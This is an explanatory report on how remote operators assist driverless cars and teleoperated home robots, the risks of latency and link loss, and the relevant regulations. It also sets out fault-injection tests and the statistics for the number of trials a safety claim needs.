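These are the companies' own descriptions. Waymo says that TÜV SÜD, a certification organisation, audited its programme in 2025 and confirmed that it followed industry guidance on remote assistance. The audit covered training, daily operations and whether the work counted as assistance or driving. Waymo does not mention, in describing the audit, how often the cars follow bad advice.

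### Tesla's limits on remote driving

Tesla lets its operators drive a car directly as a last resort, so that a badly placed car does not have to wait for someone to reach it. According to Tesla's letter, an operator can take control only at 2 mph or less and cannot drive faster than 10 mph. The car also checks the connection quality and the health of its own systems before it accepts any command. Elsewhere in the letter, Tesla says more strictly that the car must be stationary before an operator takes control.

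Waymo's nearest equivalent is much more limited. On a fast road, a specially trained agent could prompt a stopped car to move onto the shoulder at 2 mph, with the steering at fixed angles. In February 2026, Waymo said nobody had used this tool outside training.

Tesla's arrangement is the closest to a teleoperated home robot, so the lack of any description of link loss in its letter is a significant gap. A car that loses contact while an operator is driving it has to brake or take over immediately, and Tesla does not say which its cars do.

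The speed cap limits how fast a car crashes but does not prevent crashes, as three Tesla cases show. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a 'Robotaxi' in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) describes them from Tesla's reports to the US road safety regulator. In July 2025 an operator drove a car over a kerb and into a metal fence at 8 mph. In January 2026 another operator hit a construction barricade at 9 mph. In May 2026 an operator trying to free a car from a dead-end road in Houston drove it at 2 mph into a tree stump hidden on a grassy slope. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* adds that the first two cars were in Austin and carried a safety monitor but no passengers.

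All three cars were travelling below the cap. Tesla does not disclose how often its operators drive, so the crash rate is unknown, and the reports do not list the network as a cause. Even 10 mph may be too fast for an operator to avoid a nearby obstacle. If the round-trip delay and the operator's reaction time add up to half a second, the car travels 2.2 metres before it responds to something the operator has just seen. At 2 mph it travels 45 centimetres, though that speed did not prevent a collision with a stump the operator could not see.

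### The latency figures and the missing standard

Five companies disclosed at least one latency figure, in their letters or in later messages to Senator Edward J. Markey's staff. His office calls the typical values averages, but Waymo gave medians and May Mobility gave a usual range in its letter.

| Company | Typical one-way latency (ms) | Worst case (ms) | Direction of the typical figure |
|---|---|---|---|
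| May Mobility | 100 to 140 | 500 | Vehicle to operator |
| Motional | 300 | Not disclosed | Vehicle to operator |
| Motional | 80 | Not disclosed | Operator to vehicle |
| Nuro | 200 | Not disclosed | Not specified |
| Waymo, centres in the US | 150 (median) | Not disclosed | Not specified |
| Waymo, centres abroad | 250 (median) | Not disclosed | Not specified |
| Zoox | Not published | 333 | – |
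| Aurora | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | – |
| Tesla | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | – |

Markey argues that this spread shows the lack of a standard. His office found no research or federal rule that specifies the latency at which remote assistance becomes dangerous, so each company in effect sets its own limit. If a car needed an operator's guidance to escape a life-threatening situation, a slow link could keep it from escaping in time.

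Waymo had addressed this point in its February letter, before Markey published his findings. Its agents do not help with real-time collision avoidance, because the car brakes and swerves on its own. A complete answer from an agent takes "a matter of seconds", including the time to read the question. If it took five seconds, two trips across the network at 150 ms each would account for only 6% of the wait.

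Waymo's reply is convincing for collisions, but less so for a car that has stopped in a dangerous place and can't leave until a remote agent answers. Even then, the wait for an available agent will usually matter more than the latency.

The companies may also be measuring different things, which makes the spread weaker evidence. A company that times video from the camera to the operator's screen will report a higher figure than one that times a small data packet. This could explain why Motional's reported latency is almost four times higher towards the operator than towards the car, though Markey's office does not give a reason. A standard would first have to define how to measure latency.

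Markey also argues that the companies' cars depend on their operators after all if they have to pull over when they lose contact. Motional says its cars stop out of caution and so that staff can keep track of the fleet. Both can be true, since a car may need the link to keep providing rides but not to stop safely. A teleoperated robot may need the link both to keep working and to stop safely. In the same letter, Waymo calls remote driving "far more sensitive to latency" than remote assistance, so its reasoning supports a latency limit for robots that an operator steers.

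After publishing his findings, Markey asked the national road safety regulator to investigate and said he was drafting legislation, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*. In California, companies must explain how a vehicle reaches a minimal risk condition and what it does if it can't, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). They must also answer emergency officials' calls within 30 seconds. The overview does not mention a latency limit.

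California's rules for driverless cars distinguish remote assistants from remote drivers, much as remote assistance differs from teleoperation. The person wearing the headset during one of NEO's expert sessions is like a remote driver.

### Can an operator advise a home robot?

Advice works for the parts of a chore that the robot can already do. An operator might choose a shelf, approve a planned grip or mark a clear spot on the counter, and the robot would carry out the movement. A slow link then does little harm, because half a second of extra delay only makes each answer arrive half a second later. In the earlier peg-passing experiment, the same delay added about 26 seconds to each object.

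The rule fails when the robot lacks the skill the task requires. If a lid is stuck to a pan, the advice "twist it while holding the pan down" is useless to a robot that cannot control both forces at once. A driverless car rarely has this problem, because even when it needs help understanding a blocked road, it can still steer around an obstacle.

A home robot could use both methods in the same chore. Suppose the operator steers for ten minutes of an hour's work and gives advice for the rest. The earlier rough estimate for a home with few neighbouring networks was 17 gaps an hour. About three of those would interrupt direct control, and the other 14 would occur while the robot was making a movement it could finish alone.

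The balance should shift towards advice as robots improve. In 2022, about 90% of Motional's remote sessions helped cars get past unusual stationary obstacles. By March 2026 the share had fallen to about 6%, because the cars had become better at changing lanes and avoiding obstacles. This shows the software taking over one type of problem from operators, though not how far the total number of sessions fell.

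### Starting from rest, on a good connection

Operators have more time to understand the scene if they take over while a car is stationary, and the same applies to a home robot. But while a stationary car can rely on its brakes, a stationary robot may still be balancing on two legs with a wet glass slipping through its fingers. The robot should therefore confirm that its balance and grip are secure before an operator takes over. If they are not, it has to secure them by itself first.

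Tesla's connection check is useful too, but a home robot would need to repeat it. If 17 gaps an hour arrived independently, the chance of having no gap would be about 95% over the next ten seconds, but only 24% over the next five minutes. A check at the start of a session is therefore a poor predictor of the connection later on. The robot should check before each lift and leave the glass in the rack if the link looks weak.

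Companies with car fleets have also built in spare capacity that a household lacks. Waymo's four support centres, for example, can take over each other's work. This protects against failures at the operator's end, but not against the failure of a home router that is the robot's only connection. A car with poor reception may also be able to drive to an area with better coverage, whereas a robot can't reconnect by changing rooms when the whole house has lost internet.

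A mobile connection would give the robot a second route, and NEO's specification sheet lists 5G. Suppose the home broadband is down 0.5% of the time and the mobile network 1%. If they failed independently, both would be down for about 26 minutes a year. If power cuts took out both networks for another 0.1% of the time, the total would rise to about nine hours. The robot would still be running on its battery during those cuts, so it would still need a fallback, though less often than with broadband alone.

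### Speed and force caps

A speed cap also works well in a home, but it has to be based on the free space around the robot's hand. If the operator needs half a second to respond to a new obstacle, as in the car example, a hand moving at 10 centimetres a second travels 5 centimetres before the operator can respond. This is acceptable above an empty counter, but between two glasses with 2 centimetres of clearance, the hand would have to move at 4 centimetres a second or less.

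The Houston crash suggests another rule for home robots. When the operator can't see where the robot's hand is going, such as at the back of a cupboard, the robot should move slowly enough to stop when its own sensors detect contact. That response does not depend on the video or the operator.

Cars have no equivalent of a force cap, because they should touch only the road. Household chores require a robot to touch things, and each chore needs a different amount of force. A cap high enough to open the loose cabinet in the earlier experiment could be too high for a wine glass. A home robot therefore has to set the cap for each object, and may get it wrong if it misidentifies the object.

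### Which commands can a robot refuse?

A robot can reliably refuse commands that exceed a limit it can measure, such as a force, a speed or a lean that would tip it over. It has much more trouble with commands that are wrong because of what they mean, such as putting dirty plates into a cupboard, since the movements are the same as for clean plates.

Driverless cars have the same weakness, as the school bus incident showed. Zoox's general counsel, Christopher Nalevanko, told Markey that a robotaxi would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality". But a home robot that asks whether a bottle contains oil or washing-up liquid has no good way to check the answer.

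The need to touch objects makes the robot's check even harder. A car can reject any path that leads into a solid object, but a robot with that rule could never pick up a mug. It has to distinguish the mug the operator wants from the one next to it.

Teleoperation also gives the software less to check. An adviser's suggestion shows the whole path before the car moves, but each command from a headset shows only where the hand should go next. The operator sends about 100 of these commands a second. If the robot wrongly refused one in 1,000, it would interrupt the operator every ten seconds on average. The robot would do better to limit doubtful commands, for example by slowing the hand, and completely refuse only those that are clearly dangerous. The operator's display should also show when the robot is limiting a movement, or the operator may mistake the limit for network delay and push harder.

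### A stable stop, with people nearby

California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a draft of the state's rules, requires a minimal risk condition to be both stable and stopped. For a car parked at the kerb, the two are nearly the same, but a robot can be stopped and still be holding a hot pan, supporting a person or using up the battery that keeps it upright. A definition for home robots would have to cover what the robot is holding, who is touching it and how long it can stay as it is.

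Driverless car companies can also send people to a car that cannot be recovered remotely, as Motional can with its field staff. From July 2028, a new Californian law will require companies to dispatch technicians immediately when an immobilised vehicle obstructs traffic, according to Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026). The law also requires enough communications capacity for the maximum number of simultaneous remote sessions, which addresses the kind of backlog that blocked streets in San Francisco.

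A technician would arrive too late to save a slipping glass, but a resident in the next room could take it from the robot within seconds. The robot should ask for help aloud, because a message through its app may not get out if the router has failed. The company's servers could also detect that the robot has gone offline and send an alert to the owner's phone over the mobile network.

The same plan could put a resident in danger. The person nearby may be a toddler reaching for the pan, or someone who bought the robot because they cannot lift a pan. The home may also be empty. The owner could tell the robot in advance which adults can help and with what, and the robot should ask for help only with objects that are safe to take. It should also keep its arms still while someone's hands are close, even if the operator reconnects.

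California requires driverless car companies to explain to first responders how to approach a vehicle safely, tell whether it is driving itself, immobilise it and disconnect its power. Residents need similar instructions for a home robot, but in a different order. If a walking robot is holding a pan, for example, they should take the pan before switching the robot off, because it could fall and drop the pan when it loses power.

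## What do safety rules require when the link is lost, and how can a robot be tested?

From January 2027, European law will require machines to stay safe when their network connection fails, fluctuates or comes back. The law will probably cover most humanoid home robots, but it lets manufacturers choose the timeout and the fallback. International robot standards are voluntary, and American product safety law mostly applies after a product has proved dangerous.

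### The EU Machinery Regulation

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, applies in every member state from 20 January 2027 and replaces a directive from 2006. An official correction sets that date, though the law firm Osborne Clarke gives it as 14 January. Machines already on the EU market by then can stay there under the old rules. 1X's first European deliveries would probably come under the new rules.

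The regulation's clause on network failure also covers reconnection. A robot that stopped correctly when the Wi-Fi failed would still break the rule if its arm lurched when the Wi-Fi came back. The table applies this clause, and related ones on starting and control, to illustrative examples of a robot unloading the dishwasher.

| Requirement | At the dishwasher |
|---|---|
| The machine must not start unexpectedly | The arm stays still when the router comes back |
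| Nothing the machine holds may fall or fly out | The hand keeps its grip on the glass |
| A stop must go ahead once someone has ordered it | A resident tells the robot to stop just before the Wi-Fi fails, and it still stops |
| Settings must not change in an uncontrolled, hazardous way | The force cap for a wine glass does not jump back to a higher default |
| Restarting takes a deliberate action, unless an automatic machine can restart safely | An operator asks for control again before moving the arm |
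| Using one control position must lock out the others, except for stop controls | A second operator cannot move the arm while the first is connected |

Further rules apply to machines that move around as they work. Anyone who guides such a machine by remote control counts as its driver, which should include the operator in one of NEO's expert sessions. A remote-controlled machine must stop automatically and immediately if the driver loses control, if it receives a stop signal or if it detects a fault in a safety-related part. It must also stop if it detects no validation signal "within a specified time", which describes a watchdog timer. The regulation gives no figure, so the manufacturer has to choose one and justify it in the risk assessment.

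Stopping immediately can conflict with the rule against dropping things, because a wet glass that is slipping through a robot's fingers may still fall after the robot freezes. The regulation leaves some room for a gentler fallback. A machine normally has to cut power to its motors after a stop, but it may keep the power on for operational reasons if it monitors and maintains the stop. The general rules on stopping do not apply to travel, so they don't force a walking robot to cut power to its legs. An emergency stop may also trigger "safeguard movements" where necessary. A manufacturer could argue that lowering a glass onto the counter is one of these, although that wording concerns emergency stop devices, not lost links.

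Under the rules on autonomous mobile machines, a remote supervisor may only start the machine, stop it, or move it to a safe position and state, and only while they can see its working area, directly or indirectly. This excludes advice on the chore itself, which remote assistance includes. The machine must not be able to operate when the supervisory function is inactive. If a lost link makes the function inactive, a robot under this rule would have to stop washing dishes when the router failed. But the requirement for a supervisory function applies only "where relevant", so a manufacturer might argue that a home robot does not need one.

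These rules address a gap in the old law. According to an EU paper on the Austrian Parliament's website, the 2006 directive provided for a driver who rides on a machine, walks beside it or steers it remotely, but did not consider a machine with no driver.

Some home robots may fall outside the regulation, which excludes household appliances for domestic use if they come under EU rules on low-voltage or radio equipment. A robot with Wi-Fi is radio equipment, so the exclusion depends on whether it is also a household appliance. The law firm SKW Schwarz writes that humanoid robots generally count as machinery and need CE marking, which shows that a product meets EU requirements. A small wheeled robot that only wipes a kitchen counter might qualify for the exclusion more easily.

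Safety software that uses machine learning can require a separate assessment procedure if its behaviour is "self-evolving". This might apply to a program that keeps learning from the home while it decides whether the robot can stop without falling. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 will bring the EU's requirements for high-risk AI into the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). The Regulation's start date is still January 2027. The amendment also applies in Northern Ireland, according to the Northern Ireland Assembly. CMS's *Physical AI* lists further EU laws that can apply to a single robot, including those on cybersecurity, data and product liability.

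### Voluntary standards

A manufacturer can usually sell a robot without following any particular standard. In the EU, however, a manufacturer that follows a standard recognised under the Machinery Regulation can presume that its product meets the requirements the standard covers. Following a recognised standard is therefore the easiest way to show compliance.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO 13482, its standard for personal care robots, in 2014. The new edition, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, covers personal and commercial service robots but not industrial or medical ones. It deals with physical contact between people and robots, and with functional safety, meaning safety that depends on control systems working correctly. ISO registered the final draft in July 2025, but the draft was still awaiting approval in June 2026.

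A separate ISO project, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* (ISO 25785-1), covers robots that need active control to stay upright and could become unstable without power. This describes NEO's legs well, but the draft applies only to workplaces that restrict public access, and it excludes robots whose speed and direction of travel are solely under an operator's control. A walking home robot that an operator steers would therefore fall outside it on both counts. ISO refers makers of household robots to standards such as ISO 13482. The project was still at the committee draft stage in June 2026, so its text could change considerably.

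Two other efforts could help close this gap. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements*, a set of requirements common to industrial and service robots, was a working draft in April 2026. According to The Robot Report, a study group at the engineering association IEEE wants standards bodies to develop ways to measure stability, test methods for balancing robots, and rules for how these robots should respond to a fall. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025), a review of 121 studies, found that standards lag behind the technology. Most of the studies concerned physical safety, and fewer dealt with standards or robust software.

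### The United States and China

The US Consumer Product Safety Act covers household products, but it does not specify what a robot should do if it loses its connection to the operator while holding a glass, for example. The Consumer Product Safety Commission does not approve products before they go on sale. A company that learns of a defect that could create a substantial hazard must report it within 24 hours, and the commission can seek a recall. If several robots fell over whenever the Wi-Fi failed, their manufacturer would probably have to report it.

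China is writing standards for humanoids. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) describes a draft guideline from August that sets 2028 as the target date for those 100 standards and includes methods for testing what robots can do. In December, Xinhua reported that the industry ministry was consulting on plans for mandatory standards, including ones on mechanical and electrical safety and on ethical design. The ethics standard would require a robot to keep indicating that it is a robot and to protect private situations automatically. The consultation runs from 3 to 9 December 2026 and is about whether to start writing these mandatory standards, so they do not bind manufacturers yet.

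### What the rules for remote vehicles add

Remote driving is the closest legal comparison to a teleoperated robot. Germany has allowed it on public roads since December 2025, in a five-year trial under its remote driving ordinance. The Machinery Regulation specifies the required result and leaves manufacturers to assess most machines themselves, whereas California reviews a driverless car company's plans before granting a permit.

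US federal rules may eventually include a latency standard for driverless vehicles, but it would not cover home robots. On 31 March 2026, Senator Markey's office (2026) announced that he would introduce a bill on the latency between vehicles and their remote assistants, where the assistants work, what qualifications they need and what companies must report. The announcement did not propose a latency figure.

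| Rule or proposal | Does it bind a home robot maker? | Latency, takeover or staffing limit |
|---|---|---|
| EU Machinery Regulation | Yes, from 20 January 2027, unless the robot is an excluded appliance | No figure in its rules on control, network failure or remote supervision |
| ISO 13482 and its revision | No, voluntary | None in ISO's summary of the revision |
| ISO 25785-1 | No, and it excludes household use | None in ISO's summary |
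| US Consumer Product Safety Act | Yes | None |
| China's planned humanoid standards | Not yet | None announced |
| California's driverless car rules | No | Answer emergency officials' calls within 30 seconds |
| Markey's planned US bill | No | A latency standard, with no figure announced |

Of these rules, California's 30-second requirement is the closest to a takeover time, but it applies to a phone call. The closest to a staffing rule is in the Machinery Regulation, which requires machines to be designed so that operators avoid monitoring that demands lengthy concentration. A company could use that as a reason to limit how many robots one person watches, but the regulation does not set a maximum.

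No single latency limit suits every chore, so regulators could instead limit outcomes such as stopping distance or force, and let each manufacturer show by testing that its robot stays within those limits.

### Breaking the link on purpose

Fault injection means deliberately causing a fault and recording how a system responds. For a home robot, a small computer between the robot and the router can delay, reorder or discard packets according to a script. The tester triggers the fault at a chosen moment during a chore and records what the robot does. The programme proposed below uses eight faults.

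| Fault | How to cause it | Problem it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Steady delay | Add 100, 300 or 1,000 ms to the round trip | The hand presses too hard before the operator reacts |
| Jitter | Replay delays recorded on a crowded home network | The arm moves in jerks, or the robot stops too often |
| Packet loss | Discard 1, 5 or 10% of packets, from video and commands separately | The picture breaks up while commands still get through |
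| Full outage | Block everything for 0.1 seconds, 2 seconds, 1 minute or 10 minutes | The robot falls, drops something or loses its grip over time |
| One-way failure | Block only the packets that leave the robot | The operator keeps working from a frozen picture |
| Burst of old commands | Hold commands back for a second, then release them together | The arm rushes through outdated movements |
| Crash at the operator's end | Close the headset program but leave the relay server running | The relay's heartbeats keep the watchdog from running out |
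| Router restart | Unplug the router in the middle of a chore | The robot resumes before an operator has understood the scene |

The tester should repeat every fault at each step of the chore. Moving a glass from the dishwasher to the shelf has five steps: reaching into the rack, closing the fingers, carrying the glass, setting it down and drawing the hand back. A robot that always stops safely while carrying a glass may still knock over other glasses if the link fails while its hand is in the rack.

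The moments chosen within each step also affect the result, as they did in Sun and colleagues' simulations, so a manufacturer should decide how to sample them before the test. Testing at random moments shows how often a failure would happen in ordinary use. The tester should also include moments that look dangerous, such as when one foot is in the air, and report those results separately.

Some test runs should have no network fault, since a robot may also fall on a good connection. If a robot fell twice in 100 runs on a perfect network and three times in 100 runs with the link cut, the outages would account for only about one of the three falls.

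### Six things to measure

Tests need external cameras and sensors as well as the robot's own logs, because a robot that fails to detect a lost link will not log the loss. The cameras and sensors should share a clock with the computer that causes the fault.

| Measure | How to record it | Mistake to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping distance | Track the hands and feet from the moment the link fails | Starting when the watchdog runs out, which leaves out the timeout |
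| Peak force | Put a force sensor under the counter or behind the cabinet door | Averaging the force, which hides a short, hard press |
| Dropped objects | Film a weighted plastic glass, both dry and wet | Ending after ten seconds, before a slow slip becomes a drop |
| Falls | Use a safety harness with enough slack to let the robot tip | Keeping the harness tight, so that it holds the robot up |
| Takeover time | Time from the robot's request to the first command that helps | Telling the operator when the request will come |
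| Reconnection | Measure how far the hand jumps, and count the old commands the robot carries out | Testing only with the operator's hand held still |

The test also needs a pass mark for each measure. With a 200 ms timeout, a hand moving at half a metre per second should stop within 12.5 centimetres if it brakes as in the earlier example. If it travels 20 centimetres, the watchdog is reacting late or the arm is braking too gently. The pass mark for force could be 30 N, the force at which the loose cabinet in the earlier experiment began to move, but much lower for glassware.

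For takeover time, the slowest cases matter more than the average. Suppose a manufacturer wants to claim that at least 95% of takeovers take less than 24 seconds, the break-even wait for the riskiest hot pan in the earlier table. It could make that claim with 95% confidence if it tested 59 unannounced takeovers and all of them met the limit. The operators should be busy with other work when the requests arrive, as they would be on a real shift.

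### What published tests have covered

Researchers have already carried out parts of this programme. The table lists the most relevant experiments from earlier sections by the fault they caused and what they measured.

| Experiment | Fault | Main measures |
|---|---|---|
| Walking robot in an industrial cell (Ding and colleagues) | Wireless, antenna, cable and controller failures | Whether and how fast the robot reached a balanced standstill |
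| Walking robot in simulation (Sun and colleagues) | A stop triggered at many points in a task | Falls and collisions |
| Surgery simulator (Zhang, Roodabeh and Alemzadeh) | Delay, packet loss and outages, on commands only | Time, collisions and drops |
| Arm pressing on a plate (Feng and colleagues) | Delay, jitter and packet loss | Contact force and vibration |
| Small arm moving toy ducks (Zhang, Liu and Li) | Changing delay and outages | Success and time |
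| Remote-driving simulator (Trautmannsheimer and colleagues) | Delay and poor video | Speed, steering corrections and crashes |

Ding and colleagues come closest to testing a home robot's fallback, because they disabled real equipment and watched a physical humanoid stop. Zhang, Roodabeh and Alemzadeh provide the closest test of the operator's side. They varied the length of the outages and counted several kinds of error. No study in the table combined a walking robot, a live operator and a household chore, so we don't know how these problems interact. A robot might pass a balance test with empty hands and an arm test on a fixed base, then fall when it brakes while holding a heavy pan out in front of it.

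Tests on an artificial network may also be too easy, as the earlier wire-guiding experiment suggested. A manufacturer should therefore repeat some tests over real household Wi-Fi, with neighbours' networks active and someone streaming a film in the next room.

### How many trials does a claim need?

A robot that gets through 300 independent trials without a failure probably fails less than 1% of the time under the tested conditions. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n trials in a row without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The highest failure rate still compatible with a clean test, at 95% confidence, is the one for which that chance is 5%:

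(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 / n

When n is 300, p is 0.99%. Statisticians call the approximation 3 / n the rule of three. The next table shows the number of trials needed to support other claims, and how long testing takes if there are no failures and each trial lasts two minutes, including reset.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials with no failure | Trials with one failure | Time for a clean test |
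|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 2 hours |
| 2% | 149 | 236 | 5 hours |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 10 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | About 4,740 | 100 hours |

The plan has to fix the number of trials in advance. If the robot fails once in 300 trials, the result supports a failure rate below about 1.6%, and the tester cannot drop the failed run as a fluke. Repeating the whole test until the robot passes is also misleading. A robot that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 trials without a failure, but about a 40% chance of doing so at least once if its manufacturer runs the test ten times. If engineers fix the fault behind a failure, the count should restart at zero.

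At the earlier rough estimate of 17 gaps an hour, a 1% failure rate would mean a failure about every six hours of teleoperation. To show that failures happen less than once in 1,000 hours, a manufacturer would need about 51,000 trials without a failure, or 1,700 hours of testing. That much testing might be excessive if the robot could only drop a plastic cup, but reasonable if it could fall onto a child.

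Results also apply only to the conditions tested. If a manufacturer runs 300 trials without a failure, spread equally over six situations, they support a failure rate below 1% for that mix. Each situation has only 50 trials, enough to rule out a rate above about 6%. Testing all eight faults at all five steps of the glass chore, with 300 trials for each combination, would take 12,000 trials and 400 hours. Different delays, objects and floors would multiply that number, so manufacturers have to search for dangerous moments mostly in simulation, then test the worst ones physically.

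Repeated trials in the same kitchen are not fully independent. If the floor is unusually slippery there, it affects every one of them. Survey researchers correct for this with the formula

effective trials = trials / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

where m is the number of trials in each home and r describes how alike results from the same home are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With 30 trials in each of ten homes and an assumed r of 0.2, 300 trials are worth about 44. A clean result would then support a failure rate below about 6.6%, not 1%. Running one trial in each of 300 homes would avoid the problem but would be far more expensive, so a sensible compromise is to visit more homes and run fewer trials in each.

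Every real link loss after the robots go on sale adds evidence. At 17 gaps an hour, 1,000 robots teleoperated for an hour a week each would have about 17,000 gaps a week, more than the 12,000 trials planned. Because customers would bear the risk, this data can check a laboratory result but should not replace it. The Machinery Regulation will require some autonomous machines to record the decisions of their safety software and keep the data for a year. The manufacturer has to show these records only to an authority that gives a reason for asking, so customers would learn the failure rate only if the company published it.
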